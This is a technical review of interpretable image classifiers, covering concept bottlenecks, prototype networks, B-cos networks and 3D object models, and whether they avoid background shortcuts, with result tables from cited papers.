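A concept bottleneck limits a classifier to a list of named properties. Even if the list contains no scenery, the background can affect the answer by changing the predicted values of those properties.

### The model and its training

The current form of the idea comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020). A concept predictor g turns the image x into k concept values, ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f predicts the label using only those values, ŷ = f(ĉ). Training requires each image's label and true concept values, but the trained model takes only the image as input.

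One loss, L_C, measures the error in the concepts, and another, L_Y, measures the error in the label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits g to the true concepts and, separately, fits f to predict the label from the true concepts. Only after training does f receive g's predictions.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to predict the label from g's predictions.
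- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

The weight λ controls how much concept prediction errors count in joint training. Joint training is close to ordinary training when λ is near zero and approaches sequential training when λ is very large.

A person can also correct a concept value and see how the label changes, which is called an intervention. In one test, the model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. Supplying the true values of two of the ten concepts reduced its typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But with a small λ, the concepts no longer matched their names well, and correcting them made the grades slightly less accurate.

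### Birds on new backgrounds

To test the design under distribution shift, Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds, a harder variant of Waterbirds with all 200 species from CUB. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto another scene. In training, each species appeared against its own randomly chosen type of background, such as a forest path. At test time, they shuffled the backgrounds so that each species appeared against a new type. The concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the annotations of individual photographs were noisy, the researchers used majority vote to assign the same attributes to all birds of a species.

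| Training | Species error, ordinary photographs | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, ordinary photographs | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no concepts | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The bottlenecks did worse than the standard network on ordinary photographs but 13 to 15 points better on the new backgrounds. Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement on new backgrounds to species sharing concepts. A robin may always appear against the sky in training, but many other species have the same beak shape, and each appears against a different background. Beak shape is therefore less closely tied to any one background than species is.

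The bottleneck makes the background shortcut more complicated but doesn't remove it. In the training set, each species has one kind of place and one fixed list of attributes, so a network could in principle predict every attribute from the place. But if 40 of the 200 species have a hooked bill, a network that predicted hooked bills this way would have to group 40 unrelated places together. The remaining shortcut may be why the concept error roughly doubled on the new backgrounds, from about four wrong attributes per bird to about eight.

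Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. They say a bottleneck can help when the label is more strongly correlated with the spurious feature than the concepts are. Waterbirds largely fails to meet this condition. It has only two labels and two kinds of background, so an attribute found only in waterbirds appears on water in about 95% of the training images that show it, the same rate as for the waterbird label.

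The experiment also does not show how much of the gain comes from the bottleneck itself, because the concept models received 112 extra labels per picture that the standard network did not. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the concepts alongside the species, without using the predicted concepts to decide the species. This network had the lowest error of all on ordinary photographs, 16.2%. The TravelingBirds results do not include it, so they lack a comparison with a model that had the extra labels but no bottleneck.

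### Concepts predicted from the wrong part of the image

Koh and colleagues note that a concept predictor that has learned spurious correlations can still have high accuracy if the validation images contain the same correlations. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests which parts of the input affect each predicted concept. It defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that fully determines the concept's value. For "red fruit" in a picture of a fruit bowl, the region is the fruit. A model respects locality if changes outside this region do not change the predicted concept.

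They measure this in three ways. The first searches for the most damaging change outside the region. If Lⱼ is the local region of concept j, the score is

(1/k) Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, over all x′ that equal x inside Lⱼ

A score of 0 means that changes outside the region don't affect the concept predictions, and a score near 1 means that they can completely reverse them. Because searching for such changes can produce very unnatural images, the second measure uses only real images from the dataset. It compares an image with another that has the same true value for the concept but the most different predicted value. The third measure covers the region of an unrelated concept, records how much the prediction changes, and compares this with the effect of covering the concept's own region.

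Many of the concept models that Raman and colleagues tested failed to respect locality, because the concept predictors could not always tell concepts apart. This happened even on datasets without shortcuts, where using irrelevant regions gave no advantage in training. A concept's name is therefore weak evidence of what the network responds to. The failure matters most for robustness when the irrelevant region changes between training and use, as the background does in TravelingBirds.

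### Leakage

Even an accurate concept can carry information about something else, such as the background. Suppose a network gives "webbed feet" a value of 0.97 for waterbirds on water and 0.93 for waterbirds on land. Both values round to "yes", so the concept appears perfectly accurate. But a label predictor that computes 100 × value − 95 gets +2 on water and −2 on land, so its output depends on the background.

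The training method affects how easily leakage occurs. In joint training, the label loss can push g to encode whatever helps f. In sequential training, g is not trained on the label loss, but f can still learn to use stray information in g's outputs. Independent training encourages neither effect, because f is trained on true concept values, which are exactly 0 or 1. However, independent and joint training had the same species error on TravelingBirds, so leakage does not seem to have been the main source of error there.

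Newer models are more prone to leakage because they often don't use human annotations. They use CLIP to score how well a picture matches a phrase such as "hooked seabird beak", and fit a linear layer that adds up the weighted scores. Each phrase is a concept, and the list of concepts can contain hundreds or thousands of them. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage in such models. Concept-task leakage brings in information that is not on the list, while interconcept leakage occurs when the value of one concept contains information about another.

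They trace much of the interconcept leakage to the linear layer. A concept's effect on the label is often closer to a step, because the evidence changes sharply once the score is high enough to indicate the concept is present. A weighted sum cannot reproduce this shape with one concept, so training compensates by putting weight on correlated concepts, including irrelevant ones. For example, a linear model trained on satellite images treated "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for a sea or lake.

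A Hoeffding bottleneck replaces the weighted sum with a sum of curves, one for each concept. Bénard and colleagues first fit an ensemble of decision trees to the concept scores, then use the Hoeffding decomposition to split the ensemble's output into a separate function of each concept. They drop concepts whose curves contribute too little to the variation in the output and refit the model with the rest.

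To test for leakage, they added decoy concepts made from distorted, noisy copies of real concept scores. On Waterbirds, with about ten concepts allowed per class, decoys made up 86% of the concepts a linear model selected and 6% of those the Hoeffding model selected. The gain in accuracy was much smaller. Without decoys, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 67.8% for the linear model and 70.4% for the Hoeffding model.

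Bénard and colleagues also prove that an ideal version of their decomposition gives irrelevant concepts no effect. In the theorem, a concept is irrelevant if it adds nothing to the prediction of the label once the relevant concepts are known. The guarantee therefore removes the effect of redundant concepts but not of spurious ones such as "lake", which helps predict the label in the Waterbirds training data and so counts as relevant. The trained model used "harbor", "lake", "sea" and "tree" alongside bird concepts such as "duck-like body".

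### Leakage poisoning

Some designs let extra information through on purpose, because a short concept list may not contain enough to solve the task. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared designs on ordinary bird photographs, using a random quarter of the attributes. The original bottleneck design identified the species correctly 56.5% of the time, while a network without a bottleneck reached 71.4%. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector computed from the image instead of a single number and so has room for details that the list leaves out, reached 74.4%.

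The extra route becomes a problem when test images differ from the training images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random black and white pixels to the test images, then supplied the correct value of every concept. The original bottleneck model was then equally accurate on noisy and clean images, because a correction replaces the whole entry with a fixed value. The concept embedding model remained much less accurate on the noisy images. Correcting a concept selects the right vector, but the noise has already altered that vector, a problem the researchers call leakage poisoning.

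Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image. For concept i, it learns one fixed vector for "present" and one for "absent". To each it adds an image-dependent vector rᵢ(x), scaled down when the concept prediction is uncertain:

cᵢ = c̄ᵢ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) · rᵢ(x)

Here c̄ᵢ is the fixed vector and p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability that the concept is present. H is the entropy of that prediction in bits, which is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when the probability is 50%. A concept with a probability of 99% keeps 92% of the image-dependent part, and one with a probability of 70% keeps only 12%. The model then mixes the "present" and "absent" vectors in proportion to p̂ᵢ. Another loss term trains the fixed vectors to predict the label on their own, and training randomly drops the image-dependent parts so that the model learns to predict without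 them.

MixCEM matched the concept embedding model's 74.5% accuracy on clean images with a quarter of the attributes. When noise affected 5% of the pixels, MixCEM's accuracy without corrections was 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. Human corrections widened the gap, to as much as 48 percentage points on a set of animal photographs with few concepts.

On TravelingBirds, MixCEM did better than the other designs shown when the concept list was incomplete, both with and without corrections. With the full list and no corrections, ProbCBM did better than MixCEM on the new backgrounds. ProbCBM is an earlier design that also represents concepts with fixed vectors, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that these vectors help because they block information that does not belong to a concept. MixCEM's gate depends on uncertainty, which noise tends to increase, but a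 familiar, misleading background might leave the network confident and the gate open.

### Causal structure among the concepts

Another approach restricts which concepts may influence the label. An ordinary bottleneck treats all of them as direct inputs. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of lung cancer, where both smoking and a cough help to predict the disease but treating the cough does not reduce the risk. Their model arranges concepts and label in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It predicts each variable only from its direct causes:

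Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼVⱼ, over the direct causes j of variable i

If colour has no arrow to the label in the model's graph, the model cannot directly use it as a concept to predict the label. De Felice and colleagues tested this design on coloured handwritten digits and other data, and report that it reduces reliance on spurious correlations.

The protection depends on a correct graph. An automatic procedure first draws the connections that the data support, but correlations alone generally don't determine the direction of every arrow. A language model with access to scientific documents then decides the direction of the remaining arrows or removes them, by majority over ten attempts. The weights θᵢⱼ can also carry information that bypasses the graph, because a neural network computes new weights from each image. De Felice and colleagues prove that the model can approximate any function with any graph.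 This helps accuracy, but it also means that the graph alone does not rule out a shortcut.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Marconato, Bortolotti and others have studied a more general problem called reasoning shortcuts, in which a model satisfies every training constraint using concepts that do not have their intended meaning. Let β be the rule that turns concepts into a label, and let α map the true concepts to the learned ones. For true concepts c, the model predicts β(α(c)), while the correct label is β(c). If the two agree for every combination of concepts in the training data, a wrong α gives the same label loss as the correct one.

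A bird species might have either a red cap or a red breast, but never both. Of the four combinations of these features, two then give the label "yes" and two give "no". The model labels every bird correctly as long as it maps each combination to itself or to the other combination with the same label. That gives two choices for each of the four combinations, so 2⁴ = 16 mappings fit the labels perfectly. Only one of them gets both concepts right, and another swaps cap and breast.

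The swap does no harm until someone relies on the concepts. For a bird with a red cap and a plain breast, the swapped model outputs "no red cap, red breast" and the correct label "yes". If a person corrects only the first entry, the list becomes "red cap, red breast" and the label changes to "no", which is wrong. Another classifier that used these concepts for a different rule would make the same mistake.

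Concept labels can remove this ambiguity. In the example, labelling only the red cap leaves one possible mapping, because the class label then determines the breast. But concept labels do not help if the spurious feature always accompanies the concept. Suppose every waterbird in the training set has webbed feet and appears on water, while no landbird has webbed feet or appears on water. A "webbed feet" entry that responds to water then matches every concept label and every class label, so both losses can be zero. As with ordinary classifiers, the training data must contain exceptions to this correlation, or something else must favour the intended concept.

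### Comparison with the same network without a bottleneck

Most recent concept models are built on a large pretrained network, so any robustness may come from that network. The appropriate control is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on the same network's features. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) compares a linear probe with three kinds of concept model. The first takes its concepts from a general-purpose list, the second uses a list generated for the task by the language model GPT-3, and the third learns concept vectors that maximise accuracy, without a list. The table gives average accuracy after the distribution shift.

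| Test after the shift | Linear probe | General list | GPT-3 list | Learned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 54.1% | 32.0% | 46.2% | 45.0% |
| MetaShift | 80.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% | 90.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 82.6% | 81.2% | 89.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 93.7% | 89.7% | 91.8% | 95.0% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that concept-based predictions are not inherently more robust. On Waterbirds, all three bottlenecks did worse than both the probe and random guessing, although each was over 97% accurate before the shift. The two bottlenecks with concept lists beat the probe only on MetaShift. The bottleneck with learned concepts beat it on every dataset except Waterbirds, but on CIFAR-10 it was also more accurate before the shift, so part of its lead there may reflect greater capacity.

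The paper also introduces CONDA, a method that adapts a concept model to unlabelled test images. CONDA first adjusts the concept vectors so that the scores again resemble those from training, then refits the weights from concepts to labels, and finally adds a few new concepts. In place of true labels, it uses the more confident of two predictions for each image, one from the linear probe and one from CLIP without further training.

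On Waterbirds, CONDA raised the accuracy of the three models to between 60.7% and 62.7%. CLIP without further training already reached 61.1%, so the adaptation mostly brought the concept models level with one of the black-box models that guided it. CONDA also lowered the learned-concept model's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to 85.1%. When the background changed, refitting the weights alone worked about as well as using all three steps.

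Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tested three concept models that used the same frozen CLIP network on images with noise, blur, fog, missing pixels and other corruptions. At the most severe level, average accuracy fell from 70–75% to 27–35% on ImageNet and from 75–78% to 16–29% on the bird dataset CUB. The highest-scoring concept changed in 82–91% of ImageNet images and 89–100% of CUB images, so the main reason shown for almost every decision would have changed without any warning to the user.

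The underlying CLIP features changed less than the concepts did. In one model, the raw concept scores are so close together that the label predictor must first rescale them to magnify the differences. For a picture of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. Because that score typically varies by only 0.00003, the rescaled value fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the prediction changed to an egret.

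Comparing the model with a linear probe on the same features shows how much the concept layer adds to the accuracy loss from corruption. The table gives accuracy at a medium level of corruption.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CUB, clean | CUB, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
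| Post-hoc bottleneck | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Bottleneck with visual concepts | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |

On corrupted ImageNet pictures, the probe kept 71% of its clean accuracy and the bottlenecks kept 65% to 70%, so the concept layer caused little loss beyond its initial drop in accuracy. The gap was much wider on the CUB bird pictures, where the probe kept 73% and the bottlenecks 46% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues recovered part of the loss by measuring how far each concept's score moves under corruption, removing the least stable concepts and refitting the last layer. This improved accuracy on corrupted pictures by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB, while removing the same number of concepts at random never improved it.

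### Removing spurious concepts by hand

If a concept model has learned a shortcut, a person may be able to find "lake" or "forest" in its list of concepts and remove it. Correcting the concept for one image is not enough, because the model will repeat the error on the next. Bénard and colleagues therefore compared two permanent repairs on Waterbirds. They either set the contributions of all background concepts to zero and left the rest of the model unchanged, or retrained the model using only the bird concepts it had already selected. By their description, the training data contains no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, which makes this version harder than the standard one.

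| Model | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, original | 58.0% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| Hoeffding, background concepts deleted | 97.7% | 11.7% | 100.0% | 36.1% |
| Hoeffding, retrained on bird concepts | 68.1% | 41.3% | 98.9% | 82.7% |
| Linear, original | 61.2% | 22.1% | 99.7% | 88.3% |
| Linear, retrained on bird concepts | 74.5% | 35.2% | 99.6% | 77.3% |

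Deletion without retraining made the model call almost every bird a landbird. Waterbirds suffered on both backgrounds, and worst-group accuracy fell from 34.9% to 11.7%. Training had fitted the contributions of the bird concepts to work together with those of the background concepts, so removing one group upset the balance between the two classes. Retraining restored that balance and raised accuracy in both mismatched groups. (The table leaves out the linear model after deletion. Its reported accuracies, 0% in both mismatched groups and 100% in both matched ones, are those of a rule based only on the background, which a model without background concepts could hardly follow.)

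Bénard and colleagues also retrained the Hoeffding model on the background concepts alone. A pure background rule would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, but this model classified 47.6% and 23.2% of them correctly. The "background" scores must therefore contain some information about the bird. This could be due to leakage, or to vague texture words in the group, such as "lacelike" and "matted", which could describe plumage as well as scenery. Either way, sorting concepts by name does not cleanly separate bird from background.

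The loss of accuracy from deleting a concept varied with the model and the dataset. In a MetaShift task, beds appeared mostly with cats in the training set and with dogs in the test set. When Bénard and colleagues deleted the concept "cat", the linear model's accuracy on beds fell from 78% to zero, while the Hoeffding model's fell from 87% to 82%.

Retraining can also bring the shortcut back. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to mark spurious concepts in trained models. One model was a post-hoc concept bottleneck, which uses CLIP to score images against written concepts. On Waterbirds, it had used "forest" and "tree" to recognise landbirds. After the researchers removed the marked concepts and retrained the last layer on the same biased images, the model relied on "bamboo" instead. Bénard and colleagues had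 avoided this by allowing only approved bird concepts in the retrained model.

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, uses the marked concepts to change the training data. It first records how strongly each image activates them, which gives an approximate label for the background. Next, it shuffles the class labels to create a second dataset in which background and class are unrelated. A classifier η then estimates the probability that an example with class y and concept scores v comes from the shuffled data, and the training weight of image i is

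uᵢ = η(yᵢ, vᵢ) / (1 − η(yᵢ, vᵢ))

Combinations that are rarer in the real data than in the shuffled data get large weights. If the marked concepts identified the Waterbirds backgrounds perfectly, each waterbird on land would have a weight of about 14.7 and each waterbird on water about 0.27. CBDebug also blends pictures of the marked concepts into images with low weights. For example, it may add bamboo to an image of a waterbird on a lake. The table shows the results for the post-hoc bottleneck, averaged over the six people's choices.

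| Repair | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 61.2% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 66.9% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removal and retraining with new weights | 80.0% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 73.6% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug doubled worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but with a standard deviation of 16 points. Using the weights alone worked slightly better on Waterbirds, while the full method worked better on MetaShift. When a language model rather than people marked the spurious concepts, CBDebug reached 58.3% in the worst Waterbirds group. On CelebA, with the same automatic feedback, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

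Readable concepts clearly helped correct the model here, because marking a short list of concepts replaced labeling the backgrounds of thousands of images. The reweighting still depends on training images that are exceptions to the spurious correlation. The repaired model also remained far less accurate on the worst Waterbirds group than an ordinary ResNet-50 with a retrained last layer, although retraining the last layer requires some group labels and the two results come from different networks.

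## Prototypes, aligned weights and object models

A concept bottleneck depends on a list of named concepts, so a shortcut missing from the list is hard to find or remove. Some interpretable classifiers explain their decisions without named concepts, using parts of training images, the exact contribution of each pixel, or locations on a 3D model of the object. These explanations could reveal an unnamed shortcut, but the network may still use it.

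### Prototype networks

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing its patches with examples learned from the training set. The model needs image labels but no outlines of objects or their parts.

A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one per patch. Each class has a fixed number of prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. The similarity between a prototype p and a patch q is

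s(p, q) = log[(‖p − q‖² + 1) / (‖p − q‖² + ε)]

where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for identical vectors, 2.4 at a squared distance of 0.1 and 0.7 at a squared distance of 1. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity found anywhere in the image. A linear layer then adds these similarities into class scores. A prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, and a later training step adjusts the weights.

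Two extra loss terms shape the prototypes. One pulls them towards patches in images of their own class, so that every training image contains a close match, and the other pushes them away from patches in images of other classes. Training also periodically replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of its class, so a person can look up where it came from.

None of this requires a prototype to represent the object. In Waterbirds, a patch of ocean satisfies both loss terms almost as well as a webbed foot, because most waterbirds and few landbirds appear on water. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) recount in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* that Chen and colleagues noticed that some prototypes represented the background and proposed pruning them after training.

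### Removing background prototypes

ProtoPDebug, a method by Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, lets a person correct the prototypes. The person looks at each one alongside the training images that match it best and marks those that respond to irrelevant content. Training then continues with a penalty on similarity to the marked patches:

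L_forget = (1/v) Σ_y max s(p, f)

Here v is the number of classes, and the maximum is taken over the prototypes p of class y and the patches f that the person has forbidden for that class. Another term rewards the network for keeping prototypes that the person marked as good. Forbidding a patch penalizes similar content in every image, so one mark can replace many outlines.

In a controlled test with five bird species, the researchers put a coloured square on the training images of three species but not on the test images. With one marked example per square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a network trained on images without squares. An earlier method, which penalises prototypes for responding to pixels outside an outlined region, did worse even with outlines for every training image.

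Natural backgrounds took more work. For five species whose backgrounds were especially misleading, the first prototypes included branches and sky. After the person forbade the branches for one species, a prototype moved to a chain, much as a concept model in an earlier experiment switched from "forest" to "bamboo". Two rounds of correction removed all the prototypes the person objected to. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. A measure of how much of the prototypes' response falls on the bird rose more, from about 0.7 to 0.88.

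Bontempelli and colleagues also trained a network to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and tested it on images from other collections. Correcting the prototypes raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54, a large gain but still a poor result. If the score refers to the COVID class alone, labeling every test image positive would give 0.51.

The correction does not always hold. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) compares ProtoPDebug with a newer editing method, Proto-RSet, on images with confounding colour patches. It reports that when both methods used the same user's feedback, 6.3% of ProtoPDebug's prototypes still focused on the patches, compared with a substantially smaller share of Proto-RSet's.

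### When similar patches do not look alike

A person who reviews prototypes assumes that the network finds two patches similar for the same reasons a human would. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested this by replacing the prototypes of a trained bird classifier with pieces of car photographs. The altered network still identified bird species with 85% accuracy, while its explanations matched parts of birds to parts of cars. This can happen because the network compares internal feature vectors, which can be close even when the patches look nothing alike.

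They also showed that someone who can interfere with training can plant a hidden trigger in a network that classifies skin lesions. The trigger changes the diagnosis, but the displayed prototypes can look normal or even support the opposite answer. These attacks are deliberate and assume full access to the model, so they do not measure how prototype networks cope with new backgrounds, but they show that a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the network is safe.

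Background information can also leak into the features of bird patches, as it does in late masking, so removing every prototype that shows water may still leave some that depend on it.

### B-cos networks

B-cos networks, by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, change the basic operation of each layer. An ordinary unit computes wᵀx = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w), where x is its input, w its weights and cos(x, w) the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

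B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|^B · sgn(cos(x, w))

The last factor restores the sign. The output is at most ‖x‖, and it reaches this maximum only when the weights point in the same direction as the input. With B = 2, a cosine of 0.9 gives 81% of the maximum, 0.5 gives 25% and 0.1 gives 1%. A larger score for the correct class lowers the training loss, and a network can produce a large score only if the weights in its layers align with patterns in images of that class.

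The formula can also be written as

B-cos(x; w) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · wᵀx

For any one input, the cosine factor is just a number, so the unit multiplies its input by a rescaled set of weights. A whole layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and a chain of L layers multiplies by L matrices, which combine into one:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x = W(x)x

The score for "waterbird" is therefore exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. Ordinary ReLU networks also reduce to a linear map for each input, but they usually add bias terms that can't be attributed to any pixel, and people find their maps hard to read.

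W(x) depends on the input, so it accounts exactly for only one decision. Replacing the water behind a gull with a forest produces a different matrix, and the old map can't be used to predict the new score. Böhle and colleagues describe the weights as aligning with task-relevant patterns, by which they mean patterns that help predict the training labels, but the ocean behind a gull also helps predict them.

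### Locating the object and ignoring the background

Most tests of B-cos networks measure accuracy and how well the explanations locate the object. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, fine-tuned pretrained networks, including CLIP, into B-cos networks and evaluated them on both measures. For two architectures, conversion was 4.7 and 9 times faster than training a B-cos network from scratch to the same accuracy. Good localisation makes an explanation easier to use, but it does not show how the network behaves when the background changes.

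Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, using a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. An unguided B-cos ResNet-50 labelled only 43.4% of waterbirds on land correctly, so aligned weights did not prevent the shortcut. The ordinary ResNet-50s that Kirichenko and colleagues and Roder and Schweighofer trained on images matched in the same way scored 5 to 10 points lower, but differences in training settings could account for that.

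They then used the explanations to guide training. Let A⁺ be the positive contributions to the correct class and M a mask that is 1 inside a box drawn around the bird and 0 outside. The share of contributions inside the box is

EPG = Σ M·A⁺ / Σ A⁺

and guidance adds −λ · EPG to the usual loss, where λ sets its strength. This energy loss does not require the network to use the whole box, so it can ignore scenery in the corners. The researchers compared it with an L1 loss, which pushes the contributions to fill the box evenly. They drew on boxes for only 1% of the training images. They also reversed the task by asking for land or water and rewarding contributions outside the box.

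| Training | Bird task, waterbirds on land | Bird task, all test images | Background task, waterbirds on land | Background task, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |

The two tasks have identical training labels, so the same unguided network can serve both. Its overall scores imply that it followed the background on about 61% of the images where bird and background disagree. A few boxes moved the network towards either the bird or the background, but in the bird task the guided network still misclassified 44% of waterbirds on land.

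Rao and colleagues could also guide ordinary, non-B-cos networks through heatmaps computed after training, especially at the last layer. B-cos explanations responded better to guidance at the pixel level. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, the best guided B-cos networks placed 71.7% of their positive contributions inside the boxes, compared with 55.8% for ordinary ones, and they also classified more accurately.

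A test on text suggests that strong alignment can make models rely more on shortcuts. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) converted BERT and other language models to B-cos versions and counted how often each model flagged comments containing the word "black" in HateXplain, a dataset for detecting hate speech. The labels mark 49.0% of these comments as positive. Ordinary BERT flagged 52.9%, and the B-cos versions flagged 59.8% with B = 1, 56.9% with B = 1.5 and 73.5% with B = 2.5.

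Only the last increase is large. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 102 comments, which would mean that BERT and the version with B = 1.5 differ by four comments. The model with B = 2.5 also flagged more comments of every kind and gave more weight to marker tokens that carry no meaning, so its result is not due to the word alone. Wang and colleagues found that explanations become sparser as B grows, and most words contribute almost nothing. A model that relies on fewer words is easier to interpret, but it has less other evidence to use when one of those words is misleading. Wang and colleagues expect the explanations to help people find and reduce such shortcuts, but they left that test to future work.

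### Classifying with a three-dimensional model

CAVE (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025, *Escaping Plato's Cave*) builds the object's shape into the classifier. It starts from NOVUM, an earlier classifier that represents each class, such as cars or bicycles, by a box-shaped surface covered with feature vectors. Each training image comes with the object's pose, which training uses to project the surface onto the image and match each surface vector to the image features at the corresponding place. The front wheel of a bicycle therefore gets similar features from different viewpoints.

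NOVUM has tens of thousands of surface vectors, too many for a person to inspect. CAVE groups the vectors of each class into clusters and keeps only the average of each cluster, which serves as a concept without a name. To classify an image, it matches every image feature fᵢ to the most similar concept of any class, then adds up the similarities for each class:

s_y = Σᵢ cos(fᵢ, hᵢ), over the positions i whose best match hᵢ belongs to class y

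As in a BagNet, the sum does not depend on where in the picture the matches occur. The three-dimensional model shapes the features during training but is not used afterwards to check how the parts are arranged. Hiding a wheel removes only some of the evidence for "car".

The table compares CAVE with a label-free concept bottleneck and two prototype networks, all using a ResNet-50. The first four columns give accuracy on Pascal3D+ at increasing levels of occlusion. OOD-CV contains changes in pose, shape, context, texture and weather.

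| Model | No occlusion | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVE | 99.4% | 96.9% | 86.6% | 54.7% | 81.4% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 98.4% | 89.5% | 68.7% | 40.9% | 83.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 96.3% | 80.7% | 55.5% | 27.2% | 66.9% |
| PIP-Net | 96.1% | 88.3% | 73.9% | 50.1% | 63.1% |

CAVE has a clear lead under occlusion but not on OOD-CV. The preprint called its robustness superior, but the abstract of the conference version, *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (Pham, Jesslen and colleagues, 2026), describes its accuracy as competitive.

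CAVE also scored best on most measures of readability. Its concepts covered 84% of the object, compared with 53% for ProtoPNet, and they stayed on the same part of the object more consistently as the viewpoint changed. PIP-Net did better on purity, which measures whether a concept stays within one annotated part, but it was not robust to the OOD-CV shifts, where it had the lowest accuracy of the ten methods compared.

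These results do not show that readability made CAVE robust. NOVUM was robust before Pham and colleagues grouped its features into concepts, and they designed the grouping to preserve that performance. CAVE also learned from pose labels, which the competing designs did not need. The OOD-CV score combines five kinds of change, so it does not isolate reliance on backgrounds.

### Adversarial training and backgrounds

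Weights can also align with the input without a special architecture. Adversarial training trains a network on images with tiny changes chosen to make it misclassify them. This makes the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the answer, look more like the objects people see. If readable gradients went together with robustness to spurious features, these networks should rely less on backgrounds.

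Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found the opposite in many cases. They first analysed a linear model with weights θ. If an attacker can change the input by a vector of length at most ε, the prediction can move by at most ε‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. Suppose the bird and the background each have the value 1 whenever the answer is 1. Weights of (1, 0) use only the bird and have length 1, so the attacker can move the prediction by at most ε. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) give the same answer but have length 0.71, so the attacker can move it by at most 0.71ε. Using the background therefore makes the model harder to attack, as long as the correlation holds.

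The result depends on what the attacker can change. If the attacker can change every input value by up to ε, the maximum effect on the output is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 in both cases, so the background offers no protection. A background with larger values does offer protection. With a background value of 2, for example, weights of (0, 0.5) give the same output and halve the effect of the attack.

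To test the theory, the researchers evaluated 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained against changes of limited total length and ten against changes of limited size per pixel. On ImageNet-9, nine networks in the first group and five in the second had a larger background gap than ordinary networks. On Waterbirds, where the researchers retrained only the last layer, accuracy fell more than usual on mismatched backgrounds for all ten networks in the first group and six in the second.

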